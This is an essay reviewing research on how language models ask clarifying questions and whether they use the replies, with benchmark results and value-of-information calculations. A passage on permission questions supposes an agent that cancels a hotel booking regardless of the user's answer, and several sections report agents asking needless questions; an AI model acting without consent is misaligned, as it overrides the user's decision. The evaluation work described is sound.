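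Models are also bad at predicting how missing information would change their answers. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models that handle both text and images half of the material for a task. The models stated what they would answer with the other half, and the researchers then supplied it. When the task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary or its poster, the missing half changed the answer 70.1% of the time in the typical setting. The typical rate of change that models predicted never exceeded 9.6% on any task. Some of that gap came from the prompt, which told the models that repeating their answer was fine. Without this hint, the two models retested predicted more change, but still mostly too little. Testing whether the month affects a model's list therefore requires trying both months, even if the model says the month wouldn't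 matter.

### Reading the result

The interpretation of a swap depends on whether the reply was needed. A reply is needed if the plausible replies call for different outputs. Researchers should decide this before running the test, because they may be tempted to call a reply unimportant after finding that the model ignored it.

| | The output changes | The output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply needed** | The model used the reply, if the change fits it and exceeds the controls | The model ignored the reply, or its output covers every possibility |
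| **Reply not needed** | The model reacted to something that should make no difference | The question was unnecessary, but the reply did no damage |

A needed reply may leave the output unchanged for several reasons. The model may have ignored the month. It may have written a list for all seasons, which suits either reply but doesn't use the user's answer. The test may have had too few runs to detect a modest effect. Or the model may not know what people wear in Norway in July. The researcher can check this last possibility by putting the month in the original request. If the list changes then but not after the reply, the model can use the month but fails to when it comes as an answer.

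For an unneeded reply, imagine that the model asks what colour the user's suitcase is. The list should be the same for red and blue. If it isn't, and the difference exceeds the controls, the model is being swayed by an irrelevant detail, much as a medical model would be if a patient's gender altered an unrelated diagnosis. (Sometimes the label is what's wrong. Whether a trip is for work may seem irrelevant to packing until one remembers formal clothes.)

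If the list doesn't change with the colour, the model has behaved correctly after asking a pointless question, but this is no evidence that it uses replies. Model C would pass too. A model that asked only pointless questions would never receive a reply that mattered, so it could never ignore one. Only swaps of needed replies test whether a model uses them.

Changing one reply at a time can also miss a model's failure to combine replies. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn to look for information, distinguishes between an answer that changes with the evidence and one that combines several necessary facts. For example, someone travelling in January with only a cabin bag should probably wear their coat on the plane. A model could respond sensibly to the month and to the bag separately and still suggest packing the coat in the bag. Testing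 for this requires trying all four combinations of two months and two luggage options.

Even a clear pass leaves open why the model asked, since a model that asks out of habit can still use the reply.

### What researchers have actually run

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) ran the closest published experiment to a swap test on a model's own questions. They took trivia questions with several accepted answers, such as ones in which "football" could mean either of two sports, and created a simulated user for each answer. A model asked one clarifying question, each user replied to it differently, and the final answer counted as correct only if it was the one that user wanted. This scoring would mark Model B wrong for giving each user the other one's answer.

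In most of their experiments, one model asked the question and another answered after the reply, so those results don't show whether a model uses replies to its own questions. But they also merged the two into a single model, which scored 7.8 to 9.5 points higher (out of 100) on the ambiguous questions than models that answered without asking, depending on the underlying model.

This suggests that the merged model used some of the replies, but the gain was just as large, at 7.4 to 12.8 points, on questions with only one accepted answer, where there was nothing to clarify. The replies may have contained hints, because GPT-4 could see the expected answer when it wrote them, and the researchers removed only those that contained it outright. The merged model was also trained differently from the models that answered directly. Without reruns and paraphrased replies, it's hard to say how much of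 the gain came from what the replies said.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) comes equally close to such a test using a different method. One of its database requests is for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, and it's unclear whether the budget applies to both genres. A model asks a clarifying question, a larger model writes every plausible reply, and the first model answers after each one. The researchers then pool the answers and check whether they include every correct one.

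The pooled answers were complete for 37–55% of ambiguous questions about short passages and for 6–63% of ambiguous database requests, depending mainly on whether the model had first received good training in listing the possible meanings. In the cases Saparina and Lapata read, the answers could "collapse to the same interpretation" despite different replies, so some of the failures are the kind a swap test is meant to detect. But sometimes the clarifying question was bad or the simulated user left out a plausible reply, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the model ignored a reply. Pooling also discards the link between each reply and its answer, so Model B, which gets every trip backwards, would have a perfect score.

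Many other benchmarks store only one good reply per question, so swapping in a different reply would require new material. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, for instance, the simulated user gives the stored reply if the model asks the expected question and otherwise says "irrelevant".

| Study | What the researchers changed | Did the tested model ask for it? | Check on chance or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
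| Zhang and colleagues | One user's reply for another's | Only in the merged version | None |
| Saparina and Lapata | One plausible reply for another | Yes | None |
| Kong and colleagues | A reply for a placeholder | Yes | Different placeholders |
| Zhou and colleagues | A user's suggestion, removed | No | Four reruns |
| Yang and colleagues | A detail in the prompt | No | Reruns, paraphrases and an irrelevant sentence |

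Researchers have therefore carried out every major part of this design, but no published study appears to have combined them. Such a study would swap the replies to a model's own questions, run each reply many times, and compare the effect of a swap with the effect of a paraphrase. Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The database test set that Saparina and Lapata used has 131 ambiguous requests with an average of 2.3 correct answers each, which makes about 300 replies. With three wordings of each reply and 20 runs per wording, a full test would take about 18,000 short outputs per model, and a computer could check each one by running the query.

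## Are the questions needed in the first place?

Suppose a user asks for a packing list for "Oslo in July", the model asks when the trip is, and the user says "July" again. The reply should not change the list, so a masking test would record it as having no effect. If 40 of a model's 100 questions were like this, and the model used the other 60 replies perfectly, it would still appear to ignore 40% of the replies.

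A swap test has a different problem, because changing the second "July" to "January" makes the user's reply contradict their earlier statement instead of supplying a missing fact. The model's next list shows which month it went with, and either choice could be reasonable. Researchers therefore have to work out which questions were needed before they can judge how a model uses the replies.

### What a question is worth

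A question is needed to the extent that the reply can improve the result. Its value is the expected result when the model acts after the reply, minus the expected result of the best thing it could do without asking:

value = Σ_r p(r) max_a E[score(a) | r] − max_a E[score(a)]

Here r is a possible reply, p(r) is its probability, a is a possible output, and E is the average score of that output over everything the user might still mean. Suppose a list for the right month scores 1 and a list for the wrong month scores 0. If January and July are equally likely, a guess scores 0.5 on average and a list written after the reply scores 1, so the question is worth 0.5. If nine in ten people who send this request are going in January, guessing January scores 0.9 on average, so the question is worth 0.1. Questions also take the user's time and attention. If that lowers the value of asking by 0.2, the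 model should ask in the first case and guess in the second.

| Case | Best result without asking | Result after the reply | Value of the question | Worth a cost of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely months | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| A 90/10 split | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| A 90/10 split, but the wrong month scores −5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Two equally likely months, but an all-season list scores 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.15 | No |
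| The request already names the month | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A model should ask before booking a non-refundable hotel, even when its guess is probably right. It can skip asking about the month, even if it has no idea which one the user means, when a general list would be nearly as good as a tailored one.

The formula uses the best output after each reply, regardless of what the model does with that reply. If it used the model's actual output instead, a model that ignored every reply would gain nothing from asking, so all of its questions would count as unneeded and no test could detect when it ignored a reply that mattered.

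In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes roughly this calculation before each question. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It drafts some questions, simulates the user's reply to each, and estimates how good the assistant's response would be after that reply. The assistant asks the best question only if the estimated quality of its response, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than if it responded straight away.

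A simpler approach is to ask whatever most reduces uncertainty about the user, but that can favour useless questions. If a suitcase is equally likely to be any of eight colours, asking about the colour yields 3 bits of information but is worth nothing for the packing list, whereas asking whether the trip is in January or July yields 1 bit and is worth 0.5. On ambiguous trivia questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their assistant with two versions that aimed to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4 mini, those versions were about as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, their assistant cooked for users and satisfied about half of the users' hidden preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh of the questions. The users in both tests were language models, but this is still decent evidence that most questions from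 an assistant that always asks aren't needed.

Asking first may not be the most efficient way to get the information, either. Suppose a correct list scores 1, a wrong list does no harm and can be corrected by the user, and each question or correction subtracts 0.2. With two equally likely months, a model that guesses needs a correction half the time and averages 0.9, while a model that asks first always loses 0.2 and scores 0.8. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct the answers in a test with a small Llama model, their assistant needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. But corrections work only if the user notices the mistake, and the people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment accepted 39–52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged.

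### Which readings count

The calculation needs a list of the things the user might mean, and *What Is a Clarification?* proposes including only those the model can answer. The paper's example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that can name only the 2016 actor can't give a better answer after the user specifies the 1967 film.

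In the paper, a clarification is a more specific version of the user's question. It must have a single answer, and that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. Two clarifications with the same answer count as one, so "Who voiced Kaa in the 1967 film?" is the same clarification as any rewording whose answer is Sterling Holloway. The model should ask a clarifying question if it can supply two or more distinct answers, give the answer if it has only one, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

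The method estimates how many answers the model can supply by having it list plausible answers, write a clarification for each, and answer each clarification several times. It keeps the answers that the model reliably repeats. This was the best way to choose between answering, asking and abstaining in most of the settings tested. Just stating the rule in a prompt gave little consistent improvement over a generic instruction to ask when necessary.

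The rule makes sense if every failure is equally bad. Suppose the two films are equally likely and the model can name only the 2016 cast. If a correct answer scores 1 and any failure scores 0, answering "Scarlett Johansson" immediately averages 0.5. Asking first also averages 0.5, because the model has to say it can't answer if the user replies "1967". But if a wrong answer scores −1 and saying it can't answer scores 0, answering immediately averages 0 while asking first still averages 0.5. Asking is then better, even though the model can answer only one of the readings. (The paper acknowledges that its measure leaves out readings that a model recognizes but can't answer.) In this example, the model could more simply say that Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake in the 2016 film and let the user object if they meant the other one.

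The rule also ignores how likely each reading is, so it treats a 90/10 split like an even one. Zhang and Choi (2025) try to correct for this in *Clarify When Necessary*, pointing out that "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but almost never does, so asking which Boston would be a waste of time. On their account, a question is useful only if the model's answer is wrong now and would be right after the reply. The model therefore has to separate uncertainty about what the user means, which a reply can remove, from uncertainty about the facts, which a reply usually can't.

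The INTENT-SIM method simulates several conversations in which a user answers a clarifying question, then measures how widely the intended meanings are spread. An even split between two meanings has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, so the evenly split request gets priority for clarification. INTENT-SIM did better than the alternatives in four of six combinations of model and task. The models were GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2, so the idea is more relevant today than the scores. The method also ignores how much is at stake, so it would rank a hotel booking with a 90/10 split below a packing list with an even split.

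Zhang and Choi also show that asking helps less when one reading of a question is much more likely than the others. On trivia questions, when every reading counted equally, a clarifying question and its reply raised GPT-3's accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8%. They then used only the reading that matched the answer people had originally given, which should be closer to what askers usually mean. The gain fell from 18.1 points to 10.0, because GPT-3 was right 51.8% of the time without asking.

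### Questions that add little

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured how much extra questions help in software engineering. They removed some of the information from problem reports on GitHub. A question-writing model then asked about each shortened report, GPT-5 replied using the full report, and a separate coding agent tried to fix the problem.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues identify redundant questions and unanswerable ones, whose answers aren't even in the full report. If a report says that the build failed with exit code 1, the user can easily answer the redundant question "What exit code does the build return?" A scoring rule that rewards questions users can answer would reward that one, so the researchers remove redundant questions before they score anything else.

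They compared three question-writers on 250 problems:

| Who wrote the questions | Questions per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (shortened report) | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| An 8-billion-parameter model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody (full report) | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model solved three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5, which is best treated as a tie. By Toles and colleagues' recovery formula, the small model's questions recovered 75% of the gain from having the missing information, and GPT-5's recovered 69%.

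Only about 37% of the questions from either model asked for something that was missing from the shortened report and present in the full one. That makes roughly 1.1 useful replies per problem for the small model and 1.9 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's additional replies don't seem to have helped the coding agent. The most likely reason is that the two models asked about different things. The small model devoted 26% of its questions to error messages and similar details, compared with 10% for GPT-5, and this was the type of information most strongly associated with success in an earlier analysis. (The uncertainty in that analysis was large enough that the ranking is only suggestive.)

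Success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share of questions that users could answer fell. The models chose how many questions to ask, so they may have asked more about harder problems. The tie between 3.0 and 5.1 questions is better evidence because it compares averages over the same problems.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) measures excess questions directly. Half of its AskBench benchmark consists of 400 exam-style questions. A language model has removed details needed to answer them, and a checklist records what is missing. A judge model plays the user and reveals only what the tested model asks for. The redundant-question rate is the share of conversations in which the tested model asks at least one unnecessary question after it has everything on the checklist. This includes irrelevant questions about new details as well as requests for something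 the user has already said.

On these items, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a redundant-question rate of 0%, but they had few chances to ask a redundant question because they obtained everything on the checklist in only about 12% of the conversations where they gave an answer. Two small models that Zhao and colleagues trained to ask questions were more thorough. One obtained everything in 68% of cases, with a redundant-question rate of 3%, and the other did so in 81%, with a rate of 14%. Both had an accuracy of about 62%, so the second model's greater thoroughness didn't produce more correct answers.

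The other half of AskBench contains confident false claims that the model should correct. The model trained on such claims had a redundant-question rate of 46% on this half. Both trained models also became worse at answering clear requests directly. On a separate set of tasks, the original model did so for every clear request, while the trained models did so for 62.5% and 50%. All the reported rates are multiples of one-eighth, so there were probably only eight clear tasks, and these figures could easily be off by 20 points or more.

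The best evidence on stronger agents comes from Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*. They removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, covering office work, coding and the use of online tools, then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the information mattered. The agents always failed on 121 of the 285 altered tasks, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out the missing information on 70. This is a practical way to establish whether a question is needed, because it tests how the missing information affects the task instead of judging whether the wording looks ambiguous.

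Pu and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. A judge model read the runs in which an agent asked at least one question, and it flagged those with too many questions, too few, or both.

| Agent | Flagged for asking too much | Flagged for asking too little | Gain from asking, online-tool tasks | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% | 32 points | 0.07 |
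| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% | 32 points | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% | 31 points | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% | 26 points | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% | 21 points | 0.15 |

The gain is the increase in the percentage of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 gained the same amount, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. On the coding tasks, however, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from asking, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 4 and Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing, so the results don't show that GPT-5.2 should always ask fewer questions. Whether its extra questions are excessive depends on how much the user minds them.

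Pu and colleagues also varied how busy the user was. They told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. With the waiting user, it asked 266 questions, and the average share of each task that it completed was 25.6 points higher than with no user to ask. With the busy executive, it asked 124 questions and the gain was 16.7 points. The first 124 questions therefore added about 0.13 points each, and the next 142 added about half as much, 0.06 points each. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of questions came from separate runs.

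### Recognizing a gap without asking about it

Su and Cardie found that models can also ask far too little. GPT-4.1 recognized 75.5% of the ambiguous trivia questions as ambiguous, but when asked to answer them, it sought clarification on only 0.3%, partly because the instructions told it to answer directly. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, although a passage about one Jungle Book film, for example, doesn't reveal which film the user meant.

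More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at five levels of reasoning effort with an ordinary prompt that let it ask or answer. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. They suggest the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether it needed to ask.

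A model can ask unnecessary questions and still miss necessary ones, because how often it asks is separate from how well it judges when to ask. If it can't reliably tell which requests need a question, it will miss gaps when it asks rarely and pester people when it asks often. GPT-4.1, for example, called 75.5% of the 575 ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 51.8% of the 425 clear ones. If it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked 654 times instead of about twice. About 220 of those clarifying questions, or one in three, would have concerned requests that were already clear, and it would still have missed 141 ambiguous ones.

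*What Is a Clarification?* reports that the labels in this dataset are often incomplete, so some of the questions labeled "clear" probably have a second reading, and the true number of unneeded clarifying questions could be lower. It could also be higher, because some of the ambiguous questions have a dominant reading and don't need clarifying.

The *LHAW* results seem to show the same trade-off in newer models. Going from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Flash, each agent was flagged less often than the one before for asking too much, and at least as often for asking too little. No agent did well on both. An agent can even make both mistakes in one run, by asking about the format of a report but not which customers it should cover. So a prompt that simply tells a model to ask more, or to ask less, will tend to reduce one mistake and increase the other.

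### What poor selectivity implies about habit

If models ask out of habit, their questions should be poorly matched to the missing information, and some are. In Su and Cardie's data, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones. Each question in the data was a single line long, so Haiku had little to overlook.

But Haiku may have been unable to tell the two kinds of question apart. It judged 69% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, and 62% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B shows the same pattern. It barely distinguished the two groups (70% and 68%) and asked slightly more often about the clear questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished them better (55% and 30%) and also asked more selectively, on 2.3% of the ambiguous questions and 0.2% of the clear ones. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the numbers of questions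 are small. Still, this is what one would expect if the models asked because they believed something was missing and were often wrong.

A better test would compare, for each question, whether the model judges it ambiguous and whether it asks for clarification. If the model judges a question clear and asks anyway, habit is a good explanation. If it wrongly judges the question ambiguous and then asks, the cause is that misjudgment. Su and Cardie collected both kinds of response to the same questions but report only the overall rates.

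The clearest sign that models ask questions out of habit comes from a model at an early stage of training. Before Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded their small model for good questions, they trained it to imitate about 3,000 examples. At that stage it often asked for details already in the report and reused generic questions across unrelated problems. It had apparently learned what clarifying questions look like without learning when to ask them. It solved 24.2% of the problems, barely more than the 22.4% solved without any questions.

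At least one fairly recent agent, Sonnet 4.5, seems to ask more selectively than the habit account predicts. In *LHAW*, it used the question tool 0.99 times per run when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, and 0.22 times when it could work the information out and the user was busy, with intermediate cases in between. An agent that asked purely because of the form of the task would not adjust to both the need for a question and how busy the user was. So poor selectivity alone is weak evidence for habit.

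### Confirming, keeping a conversation going and asking permission

Some questions serve a purpose other than getting a missing fact, and it would be unfair to judge them by the same standard. Borah and colleagues separate questions that keep the conversation going from those that ask for context ("What topic should this be about?"), the meaning of something the user said, or practical choices such as the format. Questions that keep the conversation going were among the most common in one of their chat collections. People don't seem eager for more questions in general. When 50 participants compared a direct answer with two kinds of question, they most often preferred the answer, although they were more open to questions when the user wanted advice or help with creative work. The conversations came from older models, so today's proportions may differ.

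*How Do LLMs Ask Questions?* (Jung, Mun and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people replying to posts on a Reddit forum. The models asked fewer questions that seek confirmation or make a suggestion or offer than people did. When the prompt encouraged them to ask questions, they mostly added requests for information, whose share in one case exceeded the human share by 85 percentage points. Many of these requests came at the end of a long response and followed a template, such as "Would you like to know more about…?" The data count such questions as requests for information although they are really offers, so the count can exaggerate how much information a model is seeking.

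When a model offers to continue, it uses the reply if it continues after "yes" and stops after "no". This is easy and shows little about how the model handles a missing fact. A question like "Do any of these perspectives resonate with you?" may have no reply that should change the task, in which case there is nothing to test.

Confirming questions are harder to classify. If the user has written "Oslo in July" and the model asks "So you're travelling in July?", the question is redundant in the strict sense. It may still be worth asking before an expensive booking, in case the user mistyped or the model misread. Because the expected reply, "yes", should change nothing, a researcher must have the user say "no" to learn whether the model uses the reply.

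Asking for permission can be worthwhile even when the agent can predict the reply almost perfectly. Suppose an agent asks, "Shall I cancel your existing hotel booking?" A cancellation the user wants scores 1, an unwanted one scores −50, and leaving the booking alone scores 0. If 99% of users would agree, cancelling without asking scores 0.49 on average and asking first scores 0.99. Asking therefore adds 0.5, as much as asking which of two equally likely months the user meant. Even this understates the question's importance, because an agent that correctly guesses that the user would agree has still made a decision that belonged to the user.

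An agent uses the reply to a request for permission if it acts only with the user's consent. If it asks whether to cancel a booking, it should cancel after "yes", leave the booking alone after "no", and wait if the user doesn't reply or says something unclear. A masked reply should therefore have the same effect as "no", whereas a model that asked for the month of a trip could reasonably guess if the reply were masked. An agent also misuses the reply if it goes beyond what the user agreed to, for example if it cancels the whole stay after "Yes, but keep the first night".

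Ordinary transcripts are poor evidence here, because an agent that cancels regardless of the user's answer will appear to follow that answer 99% of the time. Researchers have to answer "no" themselves and check when any cancellation happened. If the agent cancelled the booking before a "yes" arrived, the result looks right even though the agent didn't use the answer.

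## Do models give the right answer once they have been told what was missing?

Su and Healey studied how often models answer correctly after asking a clarifying question, using PACIFIC, a collection of dialogues in which users ask about tables from companies' financial reports. In one dialogue, a user asks for a dairy company's net sales from "cream and other". The table covers 2018 and 2019, so the assistant asks which year. Later the user asks for the percentage change in net sales "in that period", the assistant asks which product, and the user says frozen kefir. Its sales rose from $1.434 million to $1.617 million, so the answer is 12.76%. To calculate this, the assistant needs the user's reply, the period from an earlier turn and two numbers from the table.

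Su and Healey separate the decision to ask from the answer that follows. They took two small models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), and trained them further on PACIFIC dialogues. GPT-4o played the user and judged the final answers. Before this training, Llama asked on 0.3% of the ambiguous turns and Qwen on 5.3%, and neither then got a single one right. These are the results after training:

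| | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked on an ambiguous turn | 68.1% | 71.3% |
| Right, if it asked | 28.4% | 18.0% |
| Right on all ambiguous turns | 19.4% | 12.8% |
| Right on a clear turn, if it answered directly | 38.0% | 35.7% |

The third row is the product of the first two (0.681 × 0.284 = 0.194 and 0.713 × 0.180 = 0.128), because an ambiguous turn counts as correct only if the model asks first and then answers correctly. The percentages fit a test set of 320 ambiguous turns, with Llama asking on 218 and getting 62 of those right, and Qwen asking on 228 and getting 41 of those right.

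If Llama had asked on every ambiguous turn and been just as accurate after asking, its overall score would have risen only from 19% to 28%. If it had asked no more often but always answered correctly afterwards, its score would have been 68%. So most of the room for improvement comes after the decision to ask. Su and Healey go further and conclude that the critical gap is in correctly interpreting the user's response.

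### What the low scores include

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The simulated user replies only "irrelevant" unless the model's question matches the one stored in the dataset. If the missing fact is the product and the model asks about the year, it never learns the product, but its wrong answer still counts as a failure to answer after clarification. Su and Healey acknowledge that some questions don't ask for the missing information, but they don't report how many.

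Much of the difficulty has nothing to do with replies, since Llama answered only 38% of the clear turns correctly, even though the user had left nothing out. Suppose that an ambiguous turn is as hard as a clear one once the user has supplied the missing fact, and that the model is always wrong after "irrelevant". Llama would then score 28.4% if about 75% of its questions matched the stored ones and it used every matching reply as well as it uses a clear request. For Qwen, the figure is 50%.

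A 25% rate of bad questions seems plausible for a small model, but 50% seems high because the missing fact in the published examples is just a year, a product or a type of expense. Qwen therefore probably loses some accuracy even after getting a good reply. But the ambiguous turns may also need harder calculations, which would lower both models' scores even if they used the reply correctly.

Su and Healey added up to nine synthetic turns to the training dialogues. With nine added, Llama's accuracy rose from 38% to 44% on clear turns and from 28% to 35% after asking a clarifying question. Qwen's rose from 36% to 40% and from 18% to 23%. For each model, the two gains were similar, as one would expect if the model's ability to read the table limits both kinds of accuracy.

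In the other experiment, they trained Llama on dialogues with a one-sentence explanation of each decision to ask or answer, and supplied explanations during the test too. Llama then got 57% of clear turns right, but only 13% of the ambiguous turns on which it asked a clarifying question. This gap suggests a problem specific to clarification, but the explanations may have helped more on clear turns by giving away answers. For example, one reads "The context lists six distinct categories", which answers a question about how many categories there are.

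Running each ambiguous turn in three ways would separate the possible causes:

| What the model receives | What a failure would suggest, if the model passes the rows above |
|---|---|
| The user's request with the missing fact written into it | It can't read the table or do the calculation |
| The stored clarifying question and the stored reply | It doesn't carry the reply over into its answer |
| Its own question and the simulated user's reply | It asked about the wrong thing |

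The second row is the most important addition because it guarantees that every model receives the right fact as a reply. PACIFIC already contains the questions and replies needed for that row. Without the row, Su and Healey's results show that learning when to ask doesn't make a small model good at answering, but they don't show how often the model fails to use the replies it receives.

### Having enough information and being right

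Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek, a benchmark of 5,251 problems that separately records whether the model obtained the facts it needed. The problems cover mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medicine and 20 Questions. In most of them, the model receives some rules and known values, asks for hidden values one at a time, and decides when to answer.

One of the problems on Huang and colleagues' project page works like this. The model has to find F3, and it knows that

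F3 = 3 × C − F1 − F2

It is also told that F2 is 25, along with two other values that don't affect F3. The hidden values it needs are C and F1. These form a minimal sufficient set, because no smaller set is guaranteed to determine the answer.

Final sufficiency is whether the facts the model has at the end allow only one answer, and final accuracy is whether its answer is correct. Suppose C is 30 and F1 is 20, so F3 is 45. A model that asks only for C learns that F3 is 65 − F1, which isn't enough to determine F3. If it guesses 45, it is right without having had enough information. A model that asks for both values and answers 55 had enough information but miscalculated.

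To make guessing less useful, Huang and colleagues group tasks into families that share an opening but have different hidden answers. A typical logic problem gives rules about a person called Alice ("if she is smart, she is jittery") and asks whether she is pleasant. In one version of the problem she is, and in the other she isn't. A model that says "yes" every time gets exactly half of them right, however confident it is and however common pleasant people are. (The mathematics problems come in only one version each, but their answers are numbers, which are hard to guess.)

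This works like a swap test on whole conversations. Both versions open the same way, so the model can tell which one it is in only from the replies to its questions. If it ignores the replies, it will average 50%. GPT-5 got 97.3% right on the hardest logic problems, where the model needs three hidden facts, so it must have used the replies correctly in nearly all of these conversations. This is very good evidence that a model can use the answers to its own questions, at least when those answers are simple facts about a puzzle.

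With only two possible answers, final accuracy still makes weak models look better than they are. On the same problems, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters got 61.8% right but had enough information only 27.5% of the time. If it always answered correctly when it had enough information and guessed at random otherwise, it would score about 64%. So it probably failed mainly because it hadn't found out enough, rather than because it ignored what it had found out.

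### Handing over all the values

In another experiment that supports this reading, Huang and colleagues gave models the logic problems with all the needed values included from the start. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then solved 97.6% of the problems that had been missing three facts. Accuracy was roughly 80–100% across the models and difficulty levels with reported results. These models can mostly work out the answer once they have the facts, so when they have to ask, their failures come largely from asking for the wrong facts or stopping too early.

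Models often stop asking questions too early because they underestimate how much they don't know. When models were asked how many facts a problem was missing and the correct answer was two, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. Huang and colleagues also tried rejecting any answer that a model gave before it had asked three questions. With this rule, Qwen3 obtained enough information in 53.2% of conversations, up from 27.5%. GPT-5-mini rose from 85.8% to 88.7%, which was not a statistically significant change.

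A model could use values given in the opening request but neglect those given in a reply. The coin-toss calculation makes that unlikely for these logic problems, because the model would have scored well below 64% if it had often ignored replies that contained enough information. PACIFIC is different mainly because its questions stay hard even after the user has clarified them.

Some problems in MT-InfoSeek also stay hard even with the missing information. In the gene-regulation tasks, the model learns whether certain genes are initially active and then must predict the state the network will settle into. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model obtained enough information in 69.3% of the easiest tasks but gave the right answer in only 54.6%, so in at least 14.7% of them it had all the facts it needed and was still wrong. It may well have used the reply and then made a mistake in simulating the network.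 GPT-5 had enough information in 95.6% of these easiest tasks and was right in 96.4%.

One of the mathematics results is probably weaker evidence of wasted replies than it appears. When four values were missing, the reported final sufficiency of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was 60.1% and its accuracy was 31.8%. Taken at face value, these figures mean the model was wrong in nearly half of the cases where it had all the missing values. However, the instructions allowed it to ask for only one value per turn, and it took 2.4 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17. It can therefore have asked for all four values in at most about 35% of the problems, not 60.1%.

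The 60.1% also matches 2.4 divided by 4, and the same pattern holds for the smaller gpt-oss model. The figure is therefore almost certainly the average share of the missing values that the model obtained, not the share of problems in which it obtained them all. If so, the model may have answered correctly about as often as it obtained all the missing values.

The medical problems come from published decision trees, in which each finding determines what to check next. A model that learns where a patient's pain is worst, and whether a finger clicks when it bends, still has to know what those findings imply. Huang and colleagues tested the models both with and without access to all 59 decision trees. The next table includes only conversations in which the model obtained all three missing findings, whether or not it followed the tree's order.

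| Model | Right without the decision trees | Right with the decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72% of 121 | 98% of 258 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 48% of 67 | 94% of 213 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 30% of 73 | 73% of 182 |

Most of the errors in the first column disappear when the model can look up what to do with the findings in a decision tree, so they don't seem to come from ignoring the replies. The comparison is rough because the trees also helped models ask better questions, so the two columns cover different sets of cases. The trees also used the same wording as the problems, which made them unusually easy to apply. But gpt-oss-20B still got 27% of cases wrong when it had every finding and the right tree, so it seems to have trouble applying the tree to the findings.

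Accuracy also varied with the order in which the model obtained the findings. Without the trees, GPT-5-mini was right in 82% of conversations where it obtained all three findings in the tree's order, and in 62% where it obtained them in another order. Harder cases might cause both the different order and the wrong answer, so this doesn't prove that the order itself reduced accuracy.

### Reading the same finished conversation

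In 20 Questions, a model asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a secret item, and a second model answers. The replies are simple, but the first model has to combine many of them. With GPT-5-mini answering, GPT-5 identified 54% of 111 common animals, places, foods and objects, while the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model identified 28%.

Better questions explain part of the difference between models. Huang and colleagues estimate that each question should remove, on average, 16.7% of the remaining uncertainty for the Qwen3 model and 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Despite this small difference, Gemini identified 48% of the objects, which suggests it made better use of the replies. But its games also ended with fewer plausible objects left, so the two models' conversations weren't equally useful.

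In the trace transfer experiment, several models read the same finished game, so the stronger models' better guesses can't come from better questions. Mistaken replies don't explain the failures either. In an audit of 1,669 replies from GPT-5-mini, two other models agreed that a different answer was correct only 0.1% of the time. The guessing model lost 72% of the 111 games, but only one game contained an identifiable error.

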